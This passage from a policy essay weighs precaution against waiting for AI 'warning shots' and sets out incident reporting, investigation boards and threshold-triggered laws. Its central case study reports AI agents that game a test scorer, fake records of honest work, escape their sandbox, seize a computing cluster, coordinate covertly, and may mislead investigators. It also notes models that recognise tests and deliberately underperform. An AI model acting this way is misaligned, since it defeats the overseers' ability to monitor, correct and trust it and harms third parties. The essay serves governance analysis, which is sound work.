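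The option-value argument for waiting holds only if the government learns something by waiting. Wildavsky argued that people often learn about a technology by using it, in which case a ban keeps the option open but prevents that learning. Option value is therefore a better argument for small, reversible steps that provide information than for stopping altogether.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein drew on this reasoning for his irreversible harm principle, a narrower form of the precautionary principle set out in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). It holds that governments should pay a premium to avoid irreversible losses, but should still ask how large the premium is and what it buys. An article in the Cato Institute's archive distinguishes two versions of the precautionary principle. The weak version, found in the 1992 Rio Declaration, holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for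 postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The strong version requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk.

Sunstein recognised that precautions can be irreversible too. Money spent on a safer power plant cannot be recovered, and a patient can die waiting for a delayed treatment. Bostrom's definition of an existential disaster supports this point because it includes permanently curtailing humanity's potential. A permanent worldwide ban on a technology that people turned out to need might qualify.

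Society can correct a harmful rule even when the harm to its victims is irreversible. If the 1962 drug law caused deaths by delaying medicines, Congress could still amend it, and the FDA later accepted less evidence for many drugs. A temporary limit on AI training would usually be easier to reverse than the release of a dangerous model. But if only one country stops training, the effects may be harder to undo, since a rival might use the time to gain a lasting military advantage.

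### An illustration with invented numbers

The danger of waiting depends on how often a serious incident is irreversible and how often a survivable one leads to good rules. Suppose each serious AI incident is irreversible with probability *q*. A survivable incident leads with probability *p* to adequate rules, which end the danger. If it doesn't, another incident eventually follows.

Every incident then has three possible outcomes. The chance of catastrophe is *q*, the chance of adequate rules is (1 − *q*)*p*, and the remaining chance is that nothing changes. If nothing changes, the process starts again, so only the relative size of the first two chances matters. The probability that catastrophe comes before adequate rules is:

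*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*p*)

If *q* is 10 per cent and *p* is 20 per cent, this is 0.1 divided by 0.28, or about 36 per cent. The table gives the result for other values. In its last row, the chance that an incident is irreversible starts at 1 per cent and doubles with each incident, so the eighth is certain to be.

| Chance that an incident is irreversible | Catastrophe comes first if *p* = 20% | If *p* = 50% | If *p* = 100% |
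|---|---|---|---|
| 1% each time | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| 10% each time | 36% | 18% | 10% |
| 1% at first, then doubling | 34% | 6% | 1% |

Even a society that learned perfectly from every survivable incident would still face the risk that the first incident is irreversible. Only rules made beforehand could reduce that risk. Responding better to incidents matters most when the danger is growing, because every missed lesson exposes society to a worse incident. Whether survivable incidents would change policy is a separate question, and none of these values for *p* is an estimate.

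The most important assumption is that all the incidents share a cause that rules can fix. Rules that stop agents from breaking out of tests might not stop someone from using a model to design a deadly virus. If only half of the new rules addressed the cause of the irreversible catastrophe, *p* would in effect fall from 20 to 10 per cent, and the 36 per cent in the table would rise to 53. If legislators learned nothing about that cause from survivable incidents, the catastrophe would eventually happen before they passed rules to prevent it, however small *q* was.

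The formula also treats adequate rules as permanent, although Coffee's regulatory sine curve suggests that they may weaken. Other simplifications could make the results too pessimistic, since repeated incidents might increase the pressure to act, or better defences might make later incidents less dangerous. The formula counts incidents rather than years, so a 36 per cent chance could be spread over a decade or a century.

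### Losing the ability to act

The illustration also depends on governments always being able to impose adequate rules once they decide to. David Collingridge questioned this in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), arguing that people can easily change a technology early in its life but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, they have built so much around it that change is slow and expensive. Downs's example of the car fits this pattern, since millions of drivers depended on their cars by the time smog became a public concern. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that would remain easy to correct after people discovered their mistakes. He did not think better forecasting would solve the dilemma.

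In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) raises a similar concern about AI, arguing that governments may lose the ability to restrain it before any catastrophe persuades them to try. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction.

He starts from one way of imposing restraint. Governments would ban training runs that use more than a set amount of computing, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and verify that other countries were doing the same. They would also restrict research that made the limit easier to evade. Fifteen developments could undermine this plan, and Barnett sorts them into four groups:

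- Governments might lose track of AI chips, through smuggling for example, or companies might find ways to defeat the monitoring.
- Training limits might stop working because developers could build dangerous models with less computing, or spread the training across many small sites.
- A developer might create or release a dangerous model.
- Restraint might become politically impossible, because society had come to depend on AI or rival countries refused inspections.

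Barnett rates five of the fifteen as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult and four as reversible. The almost irreversible ones include advances in training methods. He cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. To cover equally capable models after two years, a legal limit would have to drop to a ninth of its original level at the low end of that range, and to less than a three-thousandth at the high end. A law with a fixed limit, such as the FRONTIER Act's 10²⁶ operations, could therefore miss a growing number of dangerous models unless officials kept revising it.

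Creating a dangerous model would also be hard to undo. Training a frontier model can take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but running it may take only a few. A leading open model's files take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and nobody has found a way to prove that every copy has been deleted. Once thousands of people had downloaded a model, no agency could track down the copies as the FDA did with the poisonous elixir in 1937.

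Barnett recommends acting early because nobody knows where the points of no return are. He wants governments to track chips, keep chip production in a few places, develop ways to monitor chips, require companies to report on their models' capabilities, and negotiate with rivals. He expects these steps to cost relatively little. They would not stop AI development, but in Arrow and Fisher's terms they would preserve the option to stop it later.

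Barnett's ratings are judgements, and some could be wrong. Another problem with his advice is that a government that cannot see a point of no return can always be told that it is close. Some of the measures would also have side effects. Wildavsky warned in 1979 that anticipation would push out small organisations and concentrate risk in large ones. Barnett suggests selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and having them rent computing from big data centres instead, which would make monitoring easier but give a few companies more control over who can use AI.

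Barnett's most persuasive point is that some measures are much easier to introduce now than later. Most AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, and a handful of factories make almost all the advanced chips. Keeping records of where the chips go would be useful even if governments never restricted training, for instance to enforce export rules.

### If the harm is gradual

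Many people think AI harm is more likely to arrive gradually and leave time to correct it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that even very capable AI will probably take decades to transform the economy, because organisations have to change how they work before they can use it. They recommend building resilience rather than trying to stop the technology from spreading.

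There are good reasons to think people could learn from smaller AI failures before an irreversible one. Aviation became much safer because people learned from accidents. An AI system that tried to take control would have to escape its developer, get resources, avoid detection and then defeat the people trying to stop it. It could fail at any of these stages, and people would learn something from each failure. The attack on Hugging Face was arguably an example, since it exposed dangerous behaviour and did limited damage.

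If this view is right, *q* may be tiny. If an incident has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being irreversible and *p* is still 20 per cent, catastrophe would come first about once in 2,000 times. Expensive precautions could then do more harm than good. Someone worried about extinction would answer that a 1 in 2,000 chance of killing eight billion people still amounts to four million expected deaths. But the 1 in 10,000 would be a guess, and Wildavsky had good reason to distrust policies based on multiplying a guess by an enormous loss.

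The July attack also shows the limits of arguments based on slow adoption, because how long hospitals and banks take to adopt AI has little bearing on what happens inside a developer's own systems. The attack involved an unreleased model and was over before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

Gradual harm can also be hard to correct. Bostrom included slow but irreversible decline among his existential risks, and Barnett rates society's growing dependence on AI as difficult to reverse. People would have time to notice such a decline, but they might disagree for years about whether it was happening.

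Gradual harm is in some ways the worst case for crisis-driven policymaking, because it may never produce a focusing event. The optimistic view is therefore a better argument for continuously collecting evidence and adjusting rules than for waiting for a disaster. Governments can sometimes act without a crisis, as Congress did on acid rain.

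## Whether a smaller AI disaster would prompt enough action

Many people hope for an AI warning shot, an incident that reveals a catastrophic danger while doing limited, recoverable harm. Such an incident would provide the disaster that crisis-driven policymaking needs. FedScoop reported that the ten House members who wrote to their leaders in September 2026 wanted Congress to "respond swiftly and effectively to these warning shots before true catastrophes occur".

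This hope depends on four things going right:

1. A limited incident happens before an irreversible one.
2. People see it as evidence of the larger danger.
3. Governments act.
4. Their action fits the danger.

The last three stages together make up *p*, the chance that a survivable incident leads to adequate rules. If each has about a 58 per cent chance of going right, assuming the earlier ones have, *p* is only about 20 per cent. A response can therefore be more likely than not to succeed at each stage and still be likely to fail overall.

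### Whether a limited incident comes first

Early writers on AI safety, notably Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, often assumed that AI would seem fine until it was too late. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that this now looks less likely, partly because progress may be slow and AI systems' abilities are uneven. A system that is excellent at breaking into computers but bad at hiding its tracks may well get caught early.

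The attack on Hugging Face supports this view. *'Warning shots' for AI*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes it as the first known case where a company's AI systems escaped its control and did something that would be a serious felony if a human did it. The attack caused no major damage. 80,000 Hours was not a neutral observer, because it has treated loss of control over AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016.

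But the attack also showed how a warning could go unnoticed. OpenAI discovered it only after 19 July, when other agents set off an alarm by taking over one of the company's computing clusters. According to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, agents repeatedly tried to replace records of their actions with false evidence of honest work, but mostly failed. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, used an OpenAI model to analyse the transcripts and could not rule out that the model had misled them.

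Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expected that within six months, frontier agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. Her percentage reflects her judgement of how deceptive and ambitious the agents had become, not a measured probability. If she is right about the trend, later incidents may be harder to detect, so another visible failure is not guaranteed.

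### Whether people recognise it

In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Holly Elmore argues that warning shots work only on people who have already thought about what such an event would mean. She says several earlier ones failed because even experts disagreed about what was happening. A comment on the post quotes the essayist Gwern, who wrote that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Nothing terrible has happened yet, so a sceptic can describe the same event as a minor bug.

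Many people took the July attack seriously. *What happened*, a policy analysis, called it a "clear warning shot". It argued against dismissing the attack as hype because Hugging Face had reported it to the police before anyone knew OpenAI was involved, and because a company promoting its models would be unlikely to choose a story in which it lost control of them. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the attack a wake-up call because the agents had cooperated so well.

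*The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, by the security company Recorded Future, attributes the incident less to the agents' abilities than to OpenAI's failure to monitor them and prepare for unauthorised behaviour. Both explanations can be true, but they suggest different remedies. Better monitoring might be enough if the company was careless, whereas agents that learn to evade monitoring would be a reason to limit what companies build.

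As at Davis-Besse, information about the danger existed before the incident that made it widely known. In May and June, OpenAI agents made about 17,000 edits to an obscure German programming wiki, using it to share answers and ways around their restrictions. The public did not learn of this until September. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026) describes a 3 August letter to OpenAI in which state attorneys general cited reports of internal "red flags" before the attack.

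WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* reported two polls that showed public worry by September. YouGov found that half of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race, and AP-NORC found that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast. These figures do not show how much of the concern came from the July attack.

### Soares and the COVID-19 comparison

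Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the best-known case against relying on governments to respond. In early 2021 he had advised people worried about AI to treat pandemic policy as a practice run. If they could not get governments to ban gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new properties such as spreading more easily, he argued, they should not expect a ban on dangerous AI.

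Soares, in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), concluded that people trying to restrict virus research had achieved "approximately nothing". He thought this research should have been much easier to restrict than AI, since governments often pay for it and only a few researchers strongly want to do it. AI has enormous commercial interests behind it, and its dangers are more abstract. He argued that anyone who expects governments to respond to the next warning has to explain why sensible advisers would have more influence by then.

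Commenters objected that COVID-19 was only one case, noting that governments had prepared for the Y2K computer bug, tracked asteroids and helped secure Soviet nuclear weapons. One commenter had worked on British policy during the pandemic and found it easy to influence. Another, identified as Daniel K., said the only viable counterargument he had heard was that governments can fail at one task and succeed at a harder one. That would leave perhaps a 10 per cent chance of a sane response to AI. A defender of Soares replied that controlling advanced AI would be harder than any of these earlier successes.

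American policy on virus research has changed considerably since then. In 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to pause or review potentially dangerous experiments. On 20 July 2026 the White House approved a policy that NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) says the policy bars federal funding for such work at home and abroad, and that violators can lose eligibility for up to five years. The policy can cover any biological agent, while earlier rules relied mainly on lists.

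Soares's "approximately nothing" is therefore out of date, but the new policy only partly answers him. It came more than six years after the pandemic began. Wain-Hobson (2026), a virologist who has long criticised this research, writes in the essay *Headwinds and harm* that little happened in the United States after COVID-19, apart from a weak policy in 2024, until new leaders arrived at NIH in 2025. The prohibition is also far from a worldwide ban. It mainly restricts what the federal government funds, Congress would have to act to regulate private research, and a later president could withdraw it.

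COVID-19 was also an unclear warning about laboratories, because people still disagree about whether the virus escaped from one or spread naturally from animals. If it came from animals, governments had less reason to restrict experiments. An AI incident with a known cause might therefore get a faster response, although AI companies would have much more to lose from new rules than virologists did.

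### Why fear may not slow a race

One reply to Soares suggested that AI companies might slow down voluntarily after a warning shot. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) uses game theory to argue that fear of a catastrophe would not be enough. The paper models two rivals racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, AI that can do every kind of mental work humans do. Whoever deploys it first takes nearly all the benefits, but both suffer if it goes wrong.

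Suppose a system is worth $100 billion if it works safely, costs $10 billion to deploy, and has a 50 per cent chance of being safe. If it fails, it costs each rival company $200 billion, whichever one deployed it. A company that deploys first expects to gain $50 billion, lose $100 billion to catastrophe and pay $10 billion for deployment, a net loss of $60 billion. If its rival deploys first, it gains nothing and still expects to lose $100 billion. Its expected loss is therefore $40 billion smaller if it deploys first.

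Now suppose a warning shot convinces both companies that a catastrophe would be twice as costly:

| Expected result for one company | Catastrophe costs $200 billion | Catastrophe costs $400 billion |
|---|---|---|
| It deploys first | −$60 billion | −$160 billion |
| Its rival deploys first | −$100 billion | −$200 billion |
| Advantage of going first | $40 billion | $40 billion |

The advantage of going first does not change when a catastrophe would cost more, because the expected cost is the same whether a company comes first or second. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. A warning shot can even speed up the race if each company thinks it is more careful than its rival. If a company thinks its rival has a 40 per cent chance of being safe, instead of 50, the advantage of going first becomes $60 billion when a catastrophe costs $200 billion, and $80 billion when it costs $400 billion.

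Several of the model's assumptions favour this conclusion. It compares going first with going second, which assumes the rival will deploy regardless. If both companies held back, each would get zero, which is much better than −$60 billion. Tan cites a 2025 study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which found that rivals can have a stable reason to cooperate before a race starts if the danger outweighs the advantage of winning.

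Tan also treats a warning shot as news about how bad a catastrophe would be. The July attack mainly showed that developers had less control over their systems than they thought. If both companies in the example lowered their estimated chance of safe deployment from 50 to 10 per cent, the advantage of going first would disappear, because the prize would be worth only $10 billion on average.

Most importantly, the result holds only if nobody changes the payoffs. A law could make the company that deploys first pay $80 billion if its system proved unsafe. At a 50 per cent risk, that penalty would cost the company $40 billion on average and remove the advantage of deploying first. Guaranteeing the loser 40 per cent of the prize would have the same effect. Tan recommends both approaches and says a warning shot could work if it was severe enough to bring about these changes.

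Tan calculates that the penalty would have to be twice each rival's loss to make companies wait as long as would be best for both rivals together. No company could afford that for a global catastrophe, and there might be no survivors to collect it. He therefore suggests that companies post money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. Smaller deposits would still help. But Tan has the United States and China in mind, and neither country's law can bind the other.

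The model is a good argument against expecting fear alone to stop a race, but it isn't evidence that a warning shot can't lead to a law. AI companies responded to the July attack to some extent. A week after OpenAI's disclosure, 1,386 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to build the means to slow AI development. A prediction market cited in a reply to Soares had once given only a 7 per cent chance that a prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. In hindsight that looks too low, although some of the people who signed the letter had been worried for years. OpenAI also paused its largest planned training run, but restarted it on 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra*.

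### Rules against the wrong danger

*What happened* and Platformer both initially reported, wrongly, that the agents in the July attack had broken into Hugging Face to steal the test's answers. The independent investigation, published six weeks after the break-in, found that the agents already had a way to get every answer and were mostly trying to learn how to fool the automated scorer, which they mistakenly thought would check whether they had cheated.

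A rule based on the first account might have required companies to guard their test answers. But according to the later account, about a third of the tasks were accidentally impossible, OpenAI had trained the agents to keep trying, and the agents had found a way to communicate when they were supposed to work separately. Legislators who write a detailed remedy in the first few weeks therefore risk addressing a cause that investigators later reject.

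*What happened* also pointed out that no outside rule governs how developers isolate models during dangerous tests, when they must stop a test, or whether they must tell a victim. The AI Kill Switch Act might not fill that gap, because it excludes incidents during structured testing. Legislators may also respond to something other than the incident. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) cites a report that the Senate's bipartisan bill was motivated mainly by an Anthropic researcher's resignation.

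The virus policy has a similar problem. The Chinese news site Huxiu reports in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) that officials suspended 40 projects in 2025. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter rules, thought the new policy could be too lax or too strict. Wain-Hobson calls it excellent and accuses critics of confusing ordinary research with dangerous research. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt objective criteria for distinguishing the two.

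### When alarms become routine

Repeated minor incidents could make people less attentive. By autumn 2026, agents had reportedly attacked a gym booking website and an Australian government health site, without causing significant damage. After each harmless incident, people may expect the next one to be harmless too, even if the agents are becoming more capable.

Evidence for this kind of alarm fatigue is weak so far. In Eisensee and Strömberg's study, repetition slightly increased television coverage, but only over a few days, and nobody has shown what happens after years of AI incidents. Investigators can reduce the danger by reporting how close an incident came to serious harm as well as how much damage it did.

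### The ethics of hoping for a disaster

Someone who thinks a small disaster would save many lives later might hope for one. The hope is harmless by itself, but it can affect what people do. A researcher might delay a safeguard because it would prevent the small incidents that were supposed to persuade legislators. The victims would not have agreed to this, and the benefit would depend on a political response that may never come. An impressive attack could also make AI look powerful and persuade governments to invest more in it.

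Exaggerating an incident is wrong because it misleads people about a decision that affects them, and it is also likely to backfire. Some investors already describe talk of a slowdown as an attempt by leading AI companies to get rules that hurt their competitors, and a false claim would give them better evidence. An accurate account of the July attack, including the fact that it did little damage, is enough to show that it was serious.

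People can prepare for a disaster without wanting one. Walter Jones had an oil spill bill ready before the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground, and there is no reason to think he hoped for a spill.

### The weakest step

Getting governments to act in time looks like the step most likely to fail. A limited incident happened in 2026, and many researchers, legislators and voters recognised the danger, but Congress had passed no law in response by 4 December. A few months' delay would not be alarming by itself, but severe natural disasters did not reliably lead to better policy in the 85 countries that Nohrstedt and colleagues studied, and the American ban on funding dangerous virus research took more than six years. 80,000 Hours thinks a global AI catastrophe could happen within one to ten years, so a response that slow could easily come too late.

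It is harder to judge whether the action would fit the danger, because there is no federal law to examine yet. The thalidomide case shows that governments can respond quickly to a near miss, but the main rule Congress adopted then would not have stopped the drug. A fast response to an AI incident could also produce a rule that would not have prevented the incident.

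## Investigation boards, incident reports and laws prepared before an AI disaster

Governments would depend less on large disasters if they learned more from small incidents and decided in advance how to respond to serious ones. They could require companies to report dangerous incidents, and a permanent board could investigate the worst of them. Legislators could pass trigger laws, whose duties or powers take effect when a stated event or measurement occurs. Officials and campaigners could also prepare emergency plans and draft bills.

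### Reporting incidents

Public databases of AI failures mostly collect cases that journalists have already covered. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a confidential reporting hub, probably at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which does not regulate companies. Developers, researchers and whistleblowers could report dangerous capabilities to the hub as well as actual harm. The proposal drew on NASA's aviation reporting system, and the hub's estimated cost was $10 million to $25 million a year.

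The hub would be voluntary, so companies could choose not to report their worst incidents. After the attack on Hugging Face, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer, according to Fortune (2026).

Representative Nathaniel Moran, who later co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced a bill to make AI incident reporting mandatory on 25 June 2026, about two weeks before the attack. According to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026), he thought a separate reporting bill might win support from both parties more easily than a broad AI law.

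The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give the Commerce Department 180 days to decide which models and developers to cover. A covered developer would then have to report an incident within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that it had happened. Reportable incidents include a model trying to evade human control, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and signs that a model could greatly help with cyberattacks, weapons or AI research. Commerce would have to tell congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours if a report revealed an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, and within 30 days otherwise. Fines could reach $2 million for each day of a violation.

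The seven-day deadline would have made little difference in July, because OpenAI did not find evidence of its agents' role until a week after the attack, and it told the public the next day. A deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident can't speed up discovery. It could favour a company that monitors its agents badly, which would have less to report.

Moran's bill might have been more useful a few weeks earlier. OpenAI's agents used a secret message board throughout May and June and eventually got onto the internet, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Staff noticed the escape and cleaned up the system, but the agents broke out again two days later, unnoticed. The first escape would probably have triggered the bill's seven-day reporting deadline. That deadline would still have been too long to prevent the second escape, so Commerce would need to use its power to demand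 faster reports of urgent risks.

Moran's bill also covers near misses, but only those where something other than the company's own precautions, such as luck, prevented the harm. It exempts some behaviour that a test was designed to provoke. OpenAI's test was meant to provoke hacking but not escape, so the exemption probably would not have applied, though a company's lawyers might argue otherwise.

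The bill would keep reports out of lawsuits and exempt them from freedom of information requests. Agencies could act on the reports to prevent a risk to public safety, but could not use them to regulate or punish the developer, except to enforce the reporting duty. Pilots get similar protection when they report mistakes, which probably makes them more honest. But NASA shares pilots' reports after removing the names, whereas the bill does not require Commerce to publish anything. If Commerce published nothing, one company could repeat a mistake that another had already reported. Removing names would protect AI companies less than it protects pilots, because there are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess which one had reported.

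Secrecy has already been a problem in Europe. According to Fortune, the European Union's AI Act requires serious incidents to be reported within 15 days and the most severe within two. In September 2026 the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported its agents' takeover of the German programming wiki but would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had met the deadline. California already requires such reports, so a federal law would add to existing duties.

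### How outsiders investigated the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI investigated the July attack itself. According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company had advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, check its main findings, and worked with METR and Redwood Research on an outside assessment of the agents' behavior.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is candid about the terms:

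- Three investigators worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. The original plan was two days.
- OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. It excluded the earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the quality of the company's safeguards and remedies.
- The investigators received more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.
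- They could request more data, but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or put questions to the main model involved.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR stated that, apart from cases it pointed out, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions.
- METR took no fee, but accepted credits worth about $400,000 for running OpenAI's models.

OpenAI gave the investigators substantial access. It first supplied about 285 agent records, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out that the data was incomplete, it provided another 1,196 records from a broader search, some of them duplicates. The investigators used this evidence to correct the early claim that the agents had been stealing the test's answers.

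The narrow scope led to a political dispute. In a letter to OpenAI, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited a *New York Times* report that the company had dictated the terms and limited the data to one week. The agreed period was longer, but almost all the agent records that METR reviewed dated from 7 July or later, so the complaint is fair in substance.

The limits on subject matter were more serious than the limits on dates. The NTSB blamed the Washington midair collision largely on decisions officials had made years before, such as where to put a helicopter route. An investigator who could examine only the pilots' behaviour that week would have missed most of this. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI admitted early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". No outsider had the job of finding out why they did not.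 *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI also had not published the instructions it gave the agents.

METR acknowledged that it depends on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It said this had influenced some of its wording and redactions, although it stood by its conclusions. Even honest investigators are in a difficult position under this arrangement, because a company that dislikes one report can refuse to cooperate on the next.

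AI companies have a real interest in protecting trade secrets. But Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, points out that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose owners also have intellectual property to protect.

The records were also less reliable than a flight recorder. About 7 per cent of the agent records contained actions that the agents had faked, all on a small scale, and most were missing a little activity. The agents had gained control of the computing cluster that held the message board by 19 July, before OpenAI copied the messages. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the messages significantly but could not rule it out. An investigation law would therefore need to require developers to keep complete logs that neither their agents nor the staff under investigation could change. An opinion article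 in Common Dreams argues that companies should have to supply enough technical evidence for independent investigators to reconstruct an incident.

### A permanent board for AI

Senator Ed Markey's bill would create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. The president would appoint its five members with Senate confirmation, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*. The board could subpoena witnesses, so a company could no longer decide whether an investigation took place or which employees took part. It would also look for weaknesses in the AI supply chain and gaps in federal oversight.

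The bill's main flaw is its narrow scope. The board would review hacks by AI agents that affected federal information systems or critical infrastructure, such as power grids. Hugging Face might not qualify, and neither would the Australian government portal that OpenAI's agents accessed. An escape that a company stopped inside its own laboratory probably wouldn't qualify either, although it might reveal just as much. The board also might not cover a case in which a model helped someone design a virus without hacking anything.

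A July 2026 bill from Senator Mark Warner would instead give the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, with members selected by the secretary and other agency heads (U.S. Senate, 2026). The government could fill such a board faster than one whose members need Senate confirmation. But officials whose own agencies had missed a danger would be choosing the people who reviewed it, and a new administration might try to dismiss those people, as one did with the Cyber Safety Review Board.

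An AI board could perhaps start with a budget like the CSB's, about $14 million a year, but it would need expensive computing. The METR investigation used $400,000 worth in six days. Thirty investigations on that scale would cost $12 million in computing alone, though most incidents would be much smaller.

An AI investigation board may find it harder to recruit experts than to get funding, because the people best able to understand a frontier model often work for its developer or a competitor, or hope to. The board could borrow specialists from companies, as the NTSB does, if it had enough staff of its own to check what they told it. AI tools can help investigators handle the volume of data, but METR found that the tools made errors its investigators did not catch for some time.

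Congress could get some of the missing facts by holding hearings, which need no presidential signature, instead of creating a board. LaCasse reported that the select committee on AI that some House Democrats wanted would have subpoena power. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, suggests making company staff explain under oath how the agents took over an OpenAI research cluster. But few legislators could tell whether a technical answer was complete, and their interest might fade long before a board would have finished its work.

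### Laws that take effect at a threshold

The 1986 tax for oil spill cleanup was a trigger law because it would start only if Congress passed the rest of the legislation. A trigger law for AI could instead depend on a measurement, so stricter rules would start without a disaster or a new vote.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) borrows an idea from bank regulation, where riskier banks must automatically hold more capital. It proposes estimating how much damage a model could do by multiplying the amount of computing used to train it, its autonomy and its reach. Autonomy is scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous system anyone has built. Reach is how many other systems and users the model could affect, scored against the most widely deployed model.

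A law based on this measure might look like the following, with an invented threshold and time limit:

| Part of the law | Example |
|---|---|
| Measurement | Training computation × autonomy × reach |
| Threshold | A score above 10²⁶ |
| Duty | Cut the model off from the internet, restrict its tools and get an independent evaluation |
| Who certifies | A public agency, using evaluators the developer does not choose |
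| How it lapses | The duty ends after the score has stayed below the threshold for six months |

Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁷ operations and rates it 0.8 for autonomy. If the model is connected to few systems, its reach might be 0.05, which gives a score of 4 × 10²⁵, below the threshold. The company then lets the model work across much of its business, and the model's reach rises to 0.25. The score becomes 2 × 10²⁶ and the duty starts, although nothing has gone wrong.

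The example also shows how a reasonable formula can fail. If competitors then built models that were twice as autonomous and twice as widely connected, the first model's autonomy and reach scores would both halve. Its total would fall to 5 × 10²⁵, and the duty would lapse after six months, even though the model could do as much damage as before. Measuring autonomy and reach against a fixed reference would prevent this.

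A completely isolated model would score almost zero. OpenAI's prototype was supposed to be isolated in July, so a score based on its intended reach would have been low until it escaped. Mehta recognises that treating isolated models as harmless is dangerous and proposes a minimum reach score for the most capable ones.

The choice of certifier matters because the developer has a reason to report a low score. Mehta suggests that two offices in the Commerce Department share the work. Neither has the legal power to demand reports, so he would begin with a voluntary trial. A law should also specify what happens if the agency misses its deadline. The 1938 drug law let the product go on sale in that case. For a dangerous model, a safer rule would start the duty automatically and end it if the agency later found it unnecessary.

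Choosing the threshold early is the hardest part. A threshold that is too low burdens harmless systems and makes people distrust the rule, and one that is too high lets a dangerous system through. Congress raised the Dodd-Frank threshold fivefold within a decade, and it is still unclear whether either number was right. A fixed computing limit would also become outdated as training methods improved. Tests of dangerous capabilities are a more direct measure, but Mehta cites evidence that some models can recognise a test and deliberately do badly.

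*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) warns that people who disagree about where a threshold lies, or whether a model has crossed it, may fail to act at all. Developers have published their own thresholds, but these differ considerably, and outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a model has crossed one. Congress could write the duty and the method into law and let an agency update the numerical threshold every year. The agency would then face constant lobbying over it, as bank regulators did.

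A trigger can also give the government too much power for too long. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by limiting how long any order to suspend work on a model can last. Coffee objects to sunset clauses because a protective law could lapse once the public lost interest. That objection is much weaker here, because the underlying law would remain and officials could issue a new order if the danger continued. But officials could keep renewing orders out of habit or to punish a company they disliked. Requiring new evidence and allowing court review for each renewal would reduce that risk.

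### Plans and drafts made in advance

Even a well-designed trigger is of little use if nobody knows who should act on it. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented computers. Officials would have to know which agency was in charge, who could detect the copies, and whether anyone had the legal power to make a cloud company shut them down, and they could easily ask these questions beforehand.

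Governments have often prepared for the wrong emergency. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the country's plans did not anticipate that people without symptoms could spread a virus, as they did with COVID-19. Mengesha and colleagues therefore advise against planning mainly for the likeliest scenario. They recommend choosing scenarios that differ as much as possible, listing what a government would need to be able to do in each, and giving priority to abilities useful in many of them.

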